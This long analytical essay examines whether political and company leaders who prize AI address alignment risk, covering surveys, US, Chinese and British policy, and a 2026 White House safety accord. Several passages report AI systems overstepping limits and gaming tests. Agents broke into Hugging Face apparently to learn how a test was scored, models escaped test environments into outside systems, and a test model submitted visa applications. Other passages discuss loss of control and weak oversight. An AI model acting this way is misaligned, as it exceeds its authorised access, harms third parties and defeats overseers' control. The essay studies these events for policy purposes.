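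The result has several limitations. Respondents asked about slow and rapid progress together may feel they ought to give different answers. The question also covered any catastrophe that AI directly causes, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from loss of control and how much from, say, AI-designed weapons. We would also still need to know whether the experts who thought rapid progress likely were more worried than their colleagues.

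The forecasters also estimated the probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median "superforecaster" (a person with an outstanding record of predictions) at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. In the German survey, the public saw more risk than the experts did. The two surveys had different respondents, but also different questions. Someone can be confident that AI will cause a serious accident somewhere in the next 25 years without feeling in much personal danger.

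The panel could help show whether higher expectations of AI lead to more worry. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked the panel's members to update a forecast from the summer of 2025 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If it also asks them to update their answers about catastrophe, researchers could check whether those whose expectations rose the most also became the most worried. This would be stronger evidence than any comparison between safety researchers and everyone else, because it would compare each expert's answers with their own earlier ones.

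### Jobs and automated research

People readily connect AI's power with the risk to jobs. In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff, compared with 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

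In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff at a company that profits from AI therefore seem just as willing as other people to connect AI's abilities with job losses. Experience with AI seems to have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), users of its Claude models whose work had sped up the most were more worried about AI displacing workers.

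These findings go against a simple version of the affect heuristic, in which people who find AI more useful worry less about everything. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* also describes hope and alarm as tensions within each person rather than a division between camps. One lawyer used AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read without it.

But the risk of unemployment is easy to infer from AI's power, since an AI can threaten your job just by doing it well. Someone who thinks of AI purely as a tool can see this. To infer alignment risk, a person also has to believe that a capable AI might pursue something its makers didn't intend. So we can't assume that people who connect AI's power with unemployment will also connect it with loss of control.

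Researchers who think about extremely powerful AI don't always rank loss of control as the top risk. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about AI automating AI research, which might lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Twenty of the 25 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

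Company researchers took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, but academics could be concerned without expecting it. At least four of the nine academics named automation as a top risk, since only five of the people interviewed didn't. The sample probably leaned towards the worried, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found ten of them through referrals and contacts, some from a training programme in AI alignment.

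The researchers most often worried that automated AI research would concentrate power in a few hands, and that progress would speed up in secret. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves. Secrecy would make a loss of control over AI harder for outsiders to notice, but a concentration of power is dangerous even if the AI obeys its owners perfectly. An official who heard these concerns might conclude that the priority is making sure the right people own the most powerful AI.

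## What political and company leaders who prize AI say and do about alignment risk

When politicians in Washington, Beijing and London explain why AI matters, they usually talk about who will lead in it, and the danger they mention most readily is falling behind. They also warn about misuse, especially hacking and weapons. They mention loss of control less often, but by late 2026 all three governments had signed documents that refer to it. Signing a document doesn't show that a leader believes it, so it helps to look at what the same leaders have funded, tested, delayed or made compulsory.

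### What Vance and Trump have said

US Vice President JD Vance has talked about AI more than most politicians, and not always consistently. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned that hostile governments misuse AI for surveillance and censorship, but did not discuss AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

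But three months later, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies lose control of their AI, and that he worried about this sort of thing. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

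By September 2026, Vance was rejecting calls to slow AI development. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". A few days later, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) reported that he warned of a "Frankenstein". After a White House meeting with technology leaders on 29 September, he told reporters that many Americans imagine Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that this is "just not gonna happen" (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

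Vance named two dangers he does take seriously. One is hackers using AI, which he called the most obvious harmful use of the best models so far. The other is companies that build AI carelessly and sell products that don't work or that hurt people. So he considers failures as well as enemies, but he seems to picture the failure of an ordinary product, and he compares loss of control to killer robots in a film. That comparison doesn't address an AI system breaking into computers nobody told it to enter, which had happened two months earlier.

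His remedies fit ordinary products too. He wants to rely on competition and existing product liability law before adding new rules. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to what the company can pay. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it's worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk. Competition could make this worse if firms cut safety to stay ahead, as in the race models.

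President Trump has dismissed the risk more bluntly. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 he called himself the nation's "Hoax Buster" while rejecting the claim that AI will take over the world. Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he is reported as saying that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy". A president can be a guardrail against a company that breaks the rules, but he is less useful against a system whose makers haven't noticed what it is doing.

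Trump's early acts matched these words. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Later that year the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to test models, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

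### Safety research for the sake of winning

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's official strategy, opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. Its section on national security risks concentrates on hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

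But the plan also has a short section on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), control and robustness. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It says unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so it recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

A general who wants to put AI in a weapon has a selfish reason to pay for research on why models misbehave, even if they have never considered that an AI might resist its owners. That research could also help with alignment risk. The hopeful argument leaves out this route to safety research, in which AI's strategic value leads directly to a precaution without anyone estimating how likely a loss of control is.

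The motive has limits, though, because an army needs AI that is reliable enough to use, and it can learn whether a system is reliable in ordinary conditions by using it. It has less reason to pay to find a flaw that would appear only in a far more capable system, or only when the system had a chance to escape. It might also deploy an AI as soon as the visible failures stopped. The plan set no budget for the research and did not make a model's release depend on the results.

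### An accord that mentions alignment

Fifteen days after the "Hoax Buster" posts, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
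2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first layer names alignment risk alongside cyber, biological and chemical threats. Few documents signed by a president have been as direct about it. Yet Trump had just called the extreme version of this danger a hoax. He may see the accord as a way to prevent embarrassing accidents, or the companies may have wanted the wording more than he did. Mascellino notes that the line about unintended hacking follows incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed.

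OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". The accord allows for later laws.

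In October, a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force began putting the accord into practice. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group had adopted its charter. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

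The group also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." This is close to the third premise of the hopeful argument, since officials are finally asking someone about loss of control. But the report may describe that risk without estimating its probability, and Stan says the first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules.

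On 3 December the six companies accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
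| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting of an independent board committee (an aim, not a promise) | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet all of these deadlines before an auditor had checked anything. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the minimum standards they would check against need not exist for the first month. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that the companies and the government have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

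Wheeler's objection is the serious one. None of the four layers gives an outsider the power to stop a release, and a company that chooses what its auditor looks at can also leave out the tests it expects to fail. Under the accord, an AI company can set aside a record of failures without anyone's permission, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle boosters. Voluntary audits can still be useful, because a worried board member can cite the problems an auditor finds, and a government that later wants binding rules will have working examples.

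### What China means by human control

China's leaders have treated AI as decisive for national strength since at least 2017, when a government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI to always remain under human control. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that covers alignment risk more fully than the American plan of 2025 does. It describes a future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize control from people.

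At Davos in January 2025, Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, which a driver has to trust before pressing the accelerator. The American argument for interpretability similarly treats safety as a condition of going fast.

China's binding AI rules have mainly governed content rather than alignment risk. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the 2024 standard for that assessment is largely a list of forbidden content, starting with threats to the political system. The framework that describes AI seizing control is voluntary. The Chinese state therefore has the power to hold back an AI product, but has used it mostly to control what the product tells people. Checking whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party reveals little about whether it would deceive its developers.

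"Human control" can also mean three things: a human decides whether to fire a weapon, the authorities control the companies, or the makers can correct and switch off their AI. Only the last concerns alignment risk. A rule that humans must approve every strike would ban a missile that picks its own targets, even though the missile may do exactly what its designers intended. The same rule would allow an AI that only advises the general who approves the strikes, even though the AI could pursue an aim nobody gave it by choosing which facts to show the general.

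American and Chinese leaders have made the most progress on weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

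Vance applied the same limit to weapons in May 2026, when he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, also reports Vance's unease about a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. Neither concern is about AI escaping control, though a headline about either could easily give that impression.

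The incident channel may do more about alignment risk than the weapons agreement. If an American AI broke into a Chinese power station without orders, Chinese commanders would take it for an American attack. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But either government could also use the channel to lie about a deliberate attack, so its value depends on whether each side can check what the other tells it.

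### Britain's early start

The British government named alignment risk early, while also wanting the country to get rich from AI. In November 2023, it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They said that serious risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The government also set up an institute to test the most capable models, often before their release.

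A new government under Keir Starmer kept the institute but gave more attention to growth. In January 2025, Starmer said Britain had to move fast to win the global race in AI. In February, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the name reflected a focus on crime and national security risks, such as the use of AI to make weapons.

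Even so, research on loss of control continued under the new name. In July 2025, the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners including the Canadian government and several companies. A month earlier, the government had set aside £2 billion for its plan to expand the use of AI, more than 130 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the institute's own staff also work on control, and because research costs less than computing centres.

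Labour had also promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Britain had recognised the risk and funded tests and research, but it still hesitated to impose rules that might drive a company away. A government with less to lose might have gone further, but it might also never have had the access to unreleased models that Britain got by staying on good terms with the companies.

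### Company leaders who warn and build

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three run companies that are trying to build AI more capable than any human, and they have continued that work since signing. They expect AI to be very powerful and also see great danger in it, as the hopeful argument predicts of people who understand AI's power.

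The sceptical explanation, Vance's "Trojan horse", is that companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound impressive and because heavy regulation would keep out smaller rivals. The companies do have these motives, but some of the warnings came before the products. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in an email to Musk, made public years later in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

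A private message is better evidence of belief than a press release, but Altman was trying to interest Musk in a new project and knew that Musk feared AI. Altman's reasoning was the familiar one that a less careful rival would otherwise develop the technology first. Musk later acted on the same reasoning. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month.

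OpenAI's example shows how hard it can be to keep a promise about safety while competing. In July 2023, the company announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than humans, and pledged it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

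The tension had not eased by September 2026. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus (the document a company prepares before it sells shares to the public), laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning reveals less about the leaders' private beliefs than it seems to. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own public sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime. Postponing the public sale may ease pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't require OpenAI to delay any of its models.

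On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had seen the problem and told their superiors, so the company's failure was not a lack of knowledge. As with the warnings in NASA's files, though, a fair judgement would also need to count the warnings about problems that never occurred.

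Some company leaders who prize AI talk about safety in terms of trust rather than extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke there about building public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Both treat safety as something customers want, which gives companies a stronger reason to fix failures customers can see than to look for failures they can't.

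### Models that the staff don't trust

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

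OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Axios did not count the worried employees, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But the worried employees have seen how the models behave, which few outsiders have, and they have doubts despite their financial interest in release. The report is some evidence that working close to a powerful model can make people more aware of alignment risk, not only more enthusiastic.

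Anthropic points out in its reply that a model can be dangerous before it is released. A company that holds back a model may still use it to write code, run experiments and train the next model, which gives it access to the company's own computers with fewer outsiders watching. Keeping a model internal removes most of the risk of misuse, because criminals can't access it, but much less of the risk of losing control of it. A leader who thinks mainly about misuse could therefore believe that an unreleased model is safe and overlook what it can do inside the company.

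### A display of power and a display of failure

Two events in 2026 offer a rough comparison of what gets officials to act. In April, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. This event displayed the model's power, since the model did what its users asked and the danger was that the wrong people would use it. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

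In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview |
| May | Vance tells Air Force graduates that humans must make life-and-death decisions |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
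| 14 September | Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax |
| September | The United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 15 October | The task force adopts its charter and agrees to commission a report |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | Axios reports employees' doubts about internal models |
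| 3 December | The six companies accept deadlines for safety teams and auditors |

The timing of the accord suggests that the break-in prompted it, but can't establish this. The accord came five months after Mythos and about two months after the break-in, and Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. But officials may need five months to react to anything, so the accord could have been a delayed response to Mythos. The effect of the failures also can't be separated from the effect of the model's power, since a weaker model could not have broken in. And there is no similar country without a break-in to compare.

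The accord's wording is better evidence of what prompted it than its date. The line about models that hack "in unintended ways" fits the Hugging Face incident but not Mythos, whose hacking was intended. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and Meta had reported a similar incident. If Mythos alone had worried the drafters, we would expect a line about keeping dangerous models away from criminals. The same layer also covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, which may reflect that worry, so both kinds of event probably influenced the accord.

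There were other pressures too. Vance said on 29 September that Trump wanted to respond to Americans' concerns about AI, and congressional elections were five weeks away. The companies may have preferred a voluntary accord to the laws they might otherwise have faced. The drafts and minutes could show who asked for the line about unintended hacking and which incident they had in mind.

Trump called AI takeover a hoax two months after the break-in, and two weeks later he signed the accord, a document about monitoring alignment. Whatever caused the accord, he didn't have to change his mind in public to sign it. Similarly, fallout victims and protest did more to bring about a nuclear test ban than years of technical warnings did. Leaders can apparently respond to visible harm without first estimating the risk carefully. But such measures tend to address the last accident, and the accord's most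 specific promise is about hacking.

### What officials know when somebody asks

Speeches and accords on AI come from a few top leaders. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, has briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), the group's Leticia García Martínez reports that very few of them were up to date on AI and its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to the *Guardian*.

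This suggests that many politicians who take no interest in alignment risk have never had it explained to them, and that some will support action once someone explains it. The evidence comes from a campaigner, though, and politicians who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than most. A backbencher also has much less to lose by supporting a campaign than a minister who has promised economic growth.

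Games put people under more of that pressure. Between 2020 and 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies as AI grows more powerful, and must divide their resources between making it more capable and making it safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, their paper on the sessions, emphasises how destabilising the races were and how much a good outcome depended on cooperation between players who had reasons to compete.

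The game includes alignment risk, so the players knew about it, and many raced anyway. That supports the idea that knowing about a risk is not enough to stop people from racing. But the designers built the game around a race, players know that nobody will die, and the lessons are the organisers' impressions rather than the results of a controlled experiment. A better test would be to run the game many times with officials and vary only what they learn about the chance of losing control.

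### Not knowing, doubting and accepting

Leaders who do little about alignment risk may not know of it, may doubt it, or may believe in it but accept it to compete in a race. These cases look much the same from outside because the leader carries on in each, but different things would make the leader stop.

A leader who has never heard the argument may change course after a briefing, as some of the British parliamentarians seem to have done. Ignorance can't explain Trump's position, because he has heard of the danger and calls it a hoax. He may sincerely doubt it, or he may think that admitting it would help China or frighten investors. If he sincerely doubts it, incidents should affect his view, but he dismissed the idea of a takeover even after one as plain as the break-in at Hugging Face. He could consistently reply that a break-in is far from a world takeover.

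Vance is harder to classify because his statements changed. Speaking to a columnist in May 2025, he took the risk seriously but said he couldn't promise a pause because of China, which is close to accepting the risk. Sixteen months later, he told a room of reporters that an AI takeover would not happen. Perhaps he had learned something reassuring. Or he may have found it uncomfortable to believe that his government was running a risk it couldn't stop, and eased the discomfort by deciding that the risk was small. He may also have been candid with the columnist and told the reporters what would calm the public.

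Altman and Amodei come closest to openly accepting the risk. Both have warned of catastrophe but continued developing AI, and by September 2026 both had backed slower development. People who race only because their rivals do should welcome an agreement that binds everyone, and slow down once they have one. The accord could not test this, because it set no limit on what any of the six companies may train.
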